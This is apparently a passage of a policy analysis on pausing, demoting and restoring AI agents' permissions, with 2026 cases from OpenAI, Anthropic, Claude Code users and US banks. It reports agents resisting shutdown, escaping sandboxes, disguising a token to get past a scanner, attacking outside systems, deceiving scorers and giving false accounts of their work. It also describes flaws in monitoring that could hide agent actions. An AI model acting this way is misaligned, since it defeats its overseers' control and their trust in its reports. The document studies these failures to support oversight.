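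Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Gemini often suspected that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, so it may not have behaved as it would in real use. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and they also worked less well when Google DeepMind tried them. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's later paper covering more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, found that models were less likely to obey when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules.

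A critic of the Google DeepMind study objected that a model might still work out that a shutdown would defeat its goal, but give explicit instructions more weight. Developers cannot write an instruction for every situation in which a harmful step would be useful, which is a good reason to limit what the test can restore. If a clear rule stops the coding agent from deleting branches, its owner can return that permission with the rule attached, but the rule gives little assurance about how the agent will act in situations nobody foresaw.

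In a related test after the break-in, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's system prompt and harness. The harness changed along with the instructions, so clearer wording may not explain the whole improvement. A hundredfold reduction would also still leave about seven of 700 attackers, if the number fell in proportion.

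### Reruns that scatter or agree

Software can restart an agent from the moment before an error and record what it does next. If the reruns go wrong in unrelated ways, the agent is probably confused, but if they keep leading to the same forbidden result, it more likely has a stable tendency toward that result.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference by running each question at least thirty times and dividing the error into two parts:

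error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. The share of error due to variance is 0 if a model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors follow no pattern. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error due to variance. Even on the same question, longer runs varied more than shorter ones, though their accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

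A rerun of the coding agent scores 1 if it deletes the customer records and 0 if it does not. If two of thirty reruns delete them, the error is 2/30, or 0.067. The bias² is (2/30)², or 0.004, so variance makes up 93% of the error. If 28 of the thirty delete them, variance makes up 7%.

Under this calculation, any rare error looks like scatter, even sabotage that an agent deliberately attempts once in a hundred runs. An owner should therefore also look at what the failures have in common. Unrelated failures suggest confusion, but if they all give the agent more access, they are a warning sign even when they are rare.

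The break-in seems to be an extreme case of agreement. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them took part in the attack. But they were reading one another's messages, so they were not independent reruns. Agents that had no contact provide better evidence. On 8 July, agents set up two message boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the main board did not know about the other. Agents had also improvised boards in May. OpenAI believes this habit grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. The repeated invention points to a tendency in the model, even if the long runs also contained plenty of random error.

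### Would another agent have done the same?

Aviation and medicine have a similar problem with human error. Under an approach called just culture, investigators may apply a substitution test, in which they ask whether another competent pilot or nurse with the same training and information would probably have done the same. If so, punishing the individual achieves little, and the organisation should change the conditions that led to the error.

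With AI agents, investigators can test a substitute in the same situation instead of imagining what it would do, but the result depends largely on which substitute they choose. If they choose another copy of the same model, the high rate of participation in the attack would excuse any single agent, but it also counts against the model that nearly all of them shared. GPT-5.6 Sol is a different model, but it comes from the same developer and its agents read the same board. Another developer's model, given the same task, tools and instructions, would be a fairer substitute.

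The conditions made the attack more likely but not inevitable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Still, a few agents saw the attack and refused to join, and one called it "clearly unethical".

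The test clears an agent only when the fault lies in something any competent worker would have trusted, such as the broken test server. If every available model would break into another company when faced with an impossible task, no model should hold the permission under those conditions, including the one that lost it.

### What a confession is worth

Owners often ask an agent why it did something. The model writes its answer from the text it is given, which may be the session log or only the owner's complaint. It has no separate record of what caused the action. A question that implies wrongdoing also tends to prompt an apology, whatever the cause. If honest and bad agents both confess in 90% of cases, a confession does not change the 2% in the example above.

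For a similar reason, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from Claude Code's classifier. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and command results, the classifier did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour.

Reasoning recorded during the work is better evidence than a later confession, because nobody has yet asked the agent to account for itself. The agents in the break-in wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. They did not mention deceiving people, but recorded reasoning can be incomplete, so some may still have intended to. A confession is still a useful lead. If an agent says it found a token in a certain file, its owner can check the file and the log.

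### Stopping an agent before the diagnosis

A company doesn't need to finish any of these tests before it stops an agent. METR's investigation was planned for two days but took six, spread over more than two weeks, and used about $400,000 of computing credits. In a proposal reported by The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

A short pause does far less harm than a missed attack. If a missed attack is 200 times as harmful, the rule for comparing the two errors justifies a pause once the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.5%. The 2% in the example would be enough, even before anyone had looked for concealment.

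OpenAI waited too long to act. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and learned that the agents were using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as one of several signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI found that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the monitors were not running on these tests.

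Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the agent's activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alert is false. The company later paused much larger parts of its work.

Containment can also make diagnosis harder. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible way to prevent further harm, but METR could not question the model or rerun it with clearer instructions. Keeping a copy in an environment with no access to real systems would allow those tests without restoring any of the model's permissions.

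## Pauses and restorations at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw permissions that no customer controls. They can stop their own staff from using a model, take away its tools during training, or decide not to release it. Both companies withdrew permissions repeatedly in 2026, sometimes after an error and sometimes because a model had become more capable.

Several of these decisions concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and its weights change to make rewarded behavior more likely. The tasks often involve running code on the developer's own machines, so a model in training has permissions much like those of a working agent. The developer itself made the decision in every case below.

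| Who decided, and when | Trigger | What it withdrew | Duration | Stated condition of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before July | A long-running model got round its restrictions | Staff use of the model | Not disclosed | New safeguards, tested on earlier failures |
| OpenAI, July | The Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | More secure environments and wider monitoring |
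| OpenAI, summer | The break-in and a new model's hacking ability | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New security requirements and more evidence of good behaviour |
| OpenAI, 7 August | The new model's hacking ability | Internal work with it that missed stricter security rules | Varied | A move to a more secure environment |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | About 11 days | The gap closed and further attack tests done |
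| OpenAI, September | Deception and overstepping in tests | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | None stated |
| Anthropic, summer | Models entered real systems during tests | Cyber evaluations by outside partners | Over by 31 August | Partners follow set practices |
| Anthropic, summer | The same incidents | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, some longer | A new classifier, or manual review |

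### Probation for a long-running model

The fullest example of probation involves a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced around May that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two failures that its existing tests had not caught.

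One incident occurred during a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed computing environment that should have blocked outside access, and then posted the results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive records built on it.

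In the other case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token, so the model disguised the token by splitting it into pieces that the scanner did not recognise. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Conflicting instructions partly excuse the GitHub post, but not the hour spent looking for a way out. The disguised token is a clearer warning sign because the model knew about the limit and set out to evade it.

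OpenAI stopped internal use of the model and built new tests from these failures. Before restoring access, it also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. A new monitor tracks the whole session, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can now also inspect what the model has done.

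OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It published no counts, so the result is hard to evaluate. If the safeguards had caught every serious action in 20 replays, they might still miss up to 14% of such actions, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% at the same confidence would take about 300 replays without a serious miss. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some replays may not have tested the monitor.

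The low severity was partly due to luck. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log into machines belonging to other OpenAI employees, and failed. In another, it tried to kill every process it could on its machine, but the command timed out. Both cases would be rated more severe if the score were based on potential harm.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That is encouraging, but OpenAI could only count incidents that its monitoring or staff noticed. The user can also dismiss the monitor's warning as a false alarm and let the model continue. Claude Code's fallback to a human has the same weakness. OpenAI was also adjusting the safeguards to interrupt less often.

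On the day this account appeared, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The new monitoring had covered staff use of one model but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### The summer pauses

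After the break-in, OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a restricted way of running code and then reviewed each workload separately. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and delayed the largest planned run for longer.

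A second reason for caution came on 7 August, when OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had critical cyber capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI was applying a rule from *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as before release. The pause resembles the case of Shajari's trading agent, which loses authority when the market becomes volatile, even if it has made no error.

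On 18 August, OpenAI said it would hold its largest run while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended. It restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the restart followed new safety and security requirements, and that the company was still holding back some small experimental runs.

OpenAI also published results from testing Astra itself on the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the break-in. It checked whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The tests recreated the situation that had led to the attack. However, OpenAI did not say in advance what result would keep the run on hold, so outsiders cannot tell how much the results influenced the decision to restart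 it.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

OpenAI decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had "already correctly penalised this behaviour", according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). There is a case for this one-strike rule, because OpenAI could not fix the problem by correcting a reward that was already right. The pause for the other models would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

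Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concluded that the improvements OpenAI had announced in August were insufficient. An agent had again escaped from an environment that OpenAI believed was closed, 23 days after the company restarted its largest run. The escape used a different gap from the one in July, and the harm was much smaller.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before that, it had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. These tests were better evidence of the environments' security than eleven days without an incident would have been.

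The stated condition was still weak, because it required OpenAI to carry out red-teaming but set no result that the environments had to achieve. Afterwards, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This wording does not rule out routes that take some effort to exploit, or routes where OpenAI depends on the monitors to catch an agent using them. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

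### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due for release in October in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, including by giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. The false accounts make this overstepping harder to detect, so a clean record would be weaker evidence of good behaviour, as with Cruise.

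The model had improved in other ways, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. It wrote better, handled complex jobs alone and was less likely to give up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing when a task gets hard. The long-running model had shown the same problem. The persistence that made it useful also led it to spend an hour searching for a way out of its sandbox.

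Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. The next version did worse on honesty and on staying within its task, which supports putting new versions on probation.

Strictly, OpenAI refused a promotion here, because GPT-6.1 Astra had never had the permissions of a released model. The company named no condition under which this version could return, but it hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model while it investigates the cause. Whether that is safe depends on where the fault arose. If it came from later training, OpenAI can redo that stage, but a fault in the base model would carry over to any model built on it.

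### Anthropic's evaluations and training environments

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cyber evaluations. An outside company's test environment had mistakenly been open to the internet. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the conditions under which the external evaluations resumed. The test environment must have no internet access by default, and evaluators must check this before every evaluation. They must also confirm that each task can be solved, state what is off limits, and use a monitor that can end a run. They must phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.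 These conditions address two of the problems in the Hugging Face case, impossible tasks and weak containment.

Anthropic restored the evaluations before it had finished diagnosing the models. Its preliminary view was that the models had explained away signs that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Resuming the evaluations then is defensible if the sandbox and monitor work, since developers also use these tests to learn about such tendencies. But resuming them would have been a poor reason to give the models wider access elsewhere.

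The company also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (tasks with their tools and grading) for several weeks. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed under a new classifier, but some environments still needed a manual review and others needed an improved classifier.

Anthropic had already used a stricter form of this rule in April, when it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and let each one back only after it was repaired and passed a new review. Of all the withdrawals described here, this one came closest to judging each case on its own record. Even so, reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

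An Anthropic experiment supports withdrawing faulty training environments as well as restricting models. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. Removing a faulty environment early can therefore prevent a bad tendency from forming. If the tendency has already begun to form, a developer can go back to an earlier copy of the weights, as Anthropic did in February when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of cheating.

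### What the pauses cost

The cost of these decisions shows that developers sometimes demote their own models. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts consulted for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring and stopped developing most new features. Its teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their earlier work.

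The continuing burden may be greater than that of the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Over ten weeks, the added computing equals what those models would use in two weeks of work.

The pauses did little to interrupt sales. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI said it had not paused all research or all training, and had paused no customer-facing products. Those products included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for treating products differently, because its later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. In September, the month of the second pause and the cancelled release, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

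Most pauses lasted only weeks, but this is weaker evidence against them. Most of the published conditions concerned sandboxes, networks and monitors, which a developer can repair quickly, and a company that repairs a broken sandbox in eleven days has no reason to leave it idle for a year. A tendency in the model is harder to fix in that time. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the problem at OpenAI was apparently "more long-term and widespread" than its researchers first thought. Only the cancelled release and the abandoned September model were lasting decisions about a particular model.

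### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI wrote in September that it would slow or stop whenever it found that proceeding posed an unacceptable safety risk, and gave the summer pause as an example. The company decides for itself whether the risk is unacceptable, and it loses money if it stops. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic had to approve any of these restorations, whereas California's regulator could keep Cruise off the road until the regulator was satisfied.

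METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to check some of its safeguards, and they found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The review covered the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, when the long-running model was already back in use. If that model's sessions relied on the same system, several weeks without a detected incident are weaker evidence than they seemed.

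OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. They gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. In the pilot, two outsiders found important faults in three weeks, but they had no power to delay a restart.

Three days before it resumed training, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would reverse the current default, under which training continues unless someone makes the case for stopping. OpenAI described a full safety case, of the kind that aviation requires, as an aspiration.

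### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for managing dangerous capabilities, used to bar the company from going ahead with a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic dropped that requirement in February 2026. It now commits to delaying development only if it both considers itself the leading developer and believes that the risk of catastrophe is significant, according to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which relays a report by TIME. The company also promises to be more open about risks and to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts.

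According to that article's headline, the reason was that Anthropic could not make commitments unilaterally. If one careful company stops and its rivals continue, less careful companies still build the dangerous models. A promise that a company expects to break under pressure also gives false reassurance.

Critics say Anthropic abandoned a promise, and the new conditions do leave large gaps. The commitment to delay would not apply if Anthropic were in second place, even though its model would be just as dangerous. If Anthropic is ahead and pauses, its lead shrinks, and the reason to keep pausing may disappear before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it leads. If every developer adopted the same rule, it would bind at most one of them at any time, and perhaps none would believe it was in the lead.

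The summer of 2026 partly tested the argument about rivals. While OpenAI paused some training, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two might now release models on different timelines, just as both prepared to go public. Meta was speeding up, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI still released three models within weeks of its pause, so a company can evidently withstand a short pause on its own, though nobody has yet tested whether it could withstand one lasting a year.

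The rule for comparing the two errors shows how competition discourages withdrawal. Suppose a missed demotion would do nineteen times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. A developer should then pause once the probability that its model is unsafe exceeds 5%. If rivals would take its customers during the delay, an unnecessary pause might do the company four times as much harm. The threshold would rise to about 17% (4/23), and a company that puts the probability at 10% would no longer pause, although its model is just as dangerous. If all the rivals paused together, most of the extra harm would disappear.

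In August, Anthropic similarly called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. Verification means letting outsiders see enough to confirm that a competitor has stopped. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to competitors.

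## Why permissions widen and seldom narrow: coding agents and banks

Competition can make a developer reluctant to restrict its own model, but permissions also tend to last in companies that face no competition. One cause is a ratchet, in which people can easily widen permissions but seldom get round to narrowing them. Another is economic dependence, where withdrawing an agent's permissions would stop work that nobody else is ready to do. The two need different remedies. A better settings page would solve the problem of an engineer forgetting a permission that the agent no longer uses, but it wouldn't help a bank whose fraud checks stop when it switches off an agent.

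### How the ratchet works

An engineer notices a missing permission every time the agent stops to ask, but an excessive one causes no trouble until something goes wrong. Users therefore ask for more permissions, and hardly anyone asks for fewer. In Claude Code, a user can choose "don't ask again" when a prompt annoys them, while a rule in the settings stays until somebody removes it.

Demoting an agent also reflects on whoever approved its promotion. If a manager lets a coding agent deploy alone in March and withdraws that permission in June, people have reason to ask whether the March decision was a mistake. The manager can avoid that question by waiting for one more error before acting. This explanation of office behavior is plausible, but data on software use cannot confirm it.

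The figures do show how readily people widen permissions. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it gave in March, although the mix of users and prompts may also have changed. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so much of the approval is justified. But testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands approved most of the dangerous ones, which suggests that some approval is habitual.

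Many users turn the prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data. Anthropic does not specify whether these percentages cover all users or only those with a rule, but even in the second case, about a quarter of all users have given the agent almost unlimited use of the shell. 62% of users have bypassed the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with every prompt switched off.

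The evidence that demotion is rare is all indirect. Anthropic counted the users who had created rules, but not the rules that users later deleted. The share of users with rules would grow by 5 points whether 6% of users added their first rule and 1% deleted their last one, or 25% added one and 20% deleted one. Measuring this directly would require tracking a set of permissions for several months and counting how many the users removed, and how many of those removals came after an error.

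### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used millions of interactions to study how users' oversight changes with experience. Users with fewer than fifty sessions let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Anthropic interprets the increase as trust that builds up gradually, and adds that some users may simply have taken time to change the default, which was then manual approval. The most experienced users were also heavy users, who may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Everyone in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

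The same experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. The increase may also be smaller than it looks, because an agent that never stops for approval may do more in each turn. If it does almost twice as much, experienced users interrupt it no more often per action than new users do.

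An interruption stops the work in progress but doesn't demote the agent, which starts its next turn with the same permissions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and users who do that usually want the agent to carry on.

Wider permissions may also be justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic had Claude grade the sessions, so the result needs some caution. But if agents keep improving, sensible owners will promote them far more often than they demote them. The harm comes when an agent keeps wide permissions that the evidence no longer supports.

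Some engineers do restrict their agents, but usually by type of work and before anything has gone wrong. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Claude Code's auto mode. An engineer at Nuro switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews other people's code for him. One at Gusto does the same for live infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their accounts show that such limits are practical but not how common they are.

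### A new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow within a week or so.

This widened the agent's authority for users who had approved every command by hand, but the classifier would be a new restriction for those who had switched off all the prompts. Users who had never chosen a setting got auto mode automatically, while those who had chosen a different default kept that default unless they accepted an offer to switch. Anyone who had made bypassing the prompts the default could therefore keep doing so.

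Auto mode also ignores users' broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because the commands they allow would otherwise skip the classifier. But the rules stay in the settings file, and Anthropic explains that they apply again when the user switches to another mode. An engineer who leaves auto mode to review sensitive work by hand therefore reactivates any old Python rule, and Python programs then run without a classifier or a prompt. Anthropic could have made the restriction last by asking each user once whether to delete these rules.

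### The cost of going back

Economic dependence can keep a permission in place even if everyone involved agrees that the agent is risky. Suppose an agent does 400 hours of work a month and has a 5% chance each month of causing a $200,000 loss, so the expected loss is $10,000 a month. If people took the work back, they would make mistakes too, so suppose demotion would only halve the risk, saving $5,000 a month. Replacing the agent's 400 hours at $80 an hour would cost $32,000 a month, so the company is better off keeping the agent. Demotion would save money only if the possible loss exceeded $1.28 million.

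The $32,000 is an upper limit, because the company need not replace work worth less than $80 an hour. It can also demote the agent more narrowly. If most of the risk comes from deployments, requiring approval only for those might take 40 hours a month, cost $3,200 and save $4,000. Unlike withdrawing all the agent's permissions, this would save more than it costs, provided the reviewer really checks each deployment.

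A company's dependence on an agent can be harder to estimate than an hourly rate suggests, because companies reorganise their work around agents. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions under auto mode as under the previous default. The Nuro engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once and sometimes leaves an agent working overnight. He could not run those sessions in the same way if he had to approve each step again. According to Anthropic, users of auto mode on team and business plans complete about 25% more code changes than other users. They chose to adopt it and may have been more productive already, but if auto mode caused the whole difference, withdrawing it would cut their output by a fifth.

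The company's calculation also leaves out harm to other people. When PocketOS lost its database, car rental firms and their customers bore much of the disruption. If the incident in the example also did $1.5 million of harm to outsiders, the total loss would be $1.7 million. Halving a 5% chance of that loss would save $42,500 a month, more than the $32,000 that demotion costs. Demotion would then be worthwhile overall, but the company itself would still save only $5,000, so it would have no financial reason to demote the agent. It would break even only if contracts or courts made it pay for 72% of the harm to outsiders.

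### Skills that fade

Taking work back from an agent also becomes harder if people lose the ability to do it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that points out possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done there without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

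The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, puts the 95% confidence interval for the fall at 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Its search found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss. The review notes that the study did not assign patients at random, so a different mix of patients, the season or an existing trend could explain the fall. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a comment by clinicians, also advises caution.

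*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
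|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. Their design is stronger because it followed the same doctors in planned phases. But the results for the experienced doctors are consistent with a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss of skill is possible. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last period.

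The two studies together leave it uncertain whether occasional help from AI erodes a doctor's skill. Neither covers an engineer whose agent has taken over the work completely. The doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout, while an engineer who no longer writes or deploys code gets no practice. That engineer seems likely to lose more skill, but the colonoscopy results don't show how much more.

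In the cost example, suppose that after a year without practice people need 600 hours to do the agent's 400 hours of work. Suppose also that demotion prevents 21% fewer losses than before, the same percentage by which detection fell in Poland.

| Situation | Monthly saving from demotion | Monthly cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own loss | $5,000 | $32,000 | No |
| Including harm to outsiders | $42,500 | $32,000 | Yes |
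| Company's own loss, faded skills | $3,900 | $48,000 | No |
| Including harm to outsiders, faded skills | $33,500 | $48,000 | No |

While staff were still practised, demotion was worthwhile once the calculation included the effects on outsiders. A year later it is no longer worthwhile, although the agent is just as dangerous. A company that postpones a demotion can therefore end up with a good reason never to carry it out.

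### US banks restrict their own agents

Banks are an exception to the tendency for permissions to widen and seldom narrow. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026) reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were restricting their own in-house agents in response to OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face and other organisations. The longer text in Hindustan Times, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, added that no bank had suffered such an incident, but several had set up teams to check their own systems for similar weaknesses.

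The banks have narrowed agents' credentials and the systems agents can access. They are keeping passwords and activity records out of agents' reach, so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of what it did. They are also limiting how long an agent may work and how much it may do. Four people told Reuters that banks were reviewing kill switches, which disconnect a faulty agent from other systems.

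One of the sources said that banks were also testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt all three. Backups make a bank less dependent on the agent. A loan application can wait a few days, but if fraud detection stops, the bank has to hold payments or let them through unchecked. The cap on an agent's workload also helps, because if an agent may handle at most 500 cases a day, the bank knows how many its staff must be ready to take over.

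The report relies on unnamed sources, and several details, including the backup tests, come from only one of them. It does not give the number of banks or agents involved, and some of the controls existed before the banks tested or extended them. It is good evidence that some banks are narrowing permissions, but not that banks in general do so readily.

Banks may have found this easier than other companies for two reasons. The incident happened elsewhere, so no manager had to admit that the bank's own agent had failed or that promoting it had been a mistake. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had also already begun asking about AI in higher-risk work and about controls such as kill switches, as The Daily Record (2026) reported in June, before the break-in.

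The information company Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 US bankers in the first half of 2026 and asked in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Of those surveyed, 34% chose kill switches and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* adds the two figures together in its headline, but a bank's least prepared area may still be adequate. Banks also need another way to do the AI's work, because without one they will hesitate to use a kill switch.

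### Permissions that expire

The simplest way to keep permissions from only widening is to give each one an end date, so that the agent's authority narrows if nobody acts. AgentCap's sample policy is an extreme example, with payment permits that last thirty seconds. The banks' limits on working time are a milder version.

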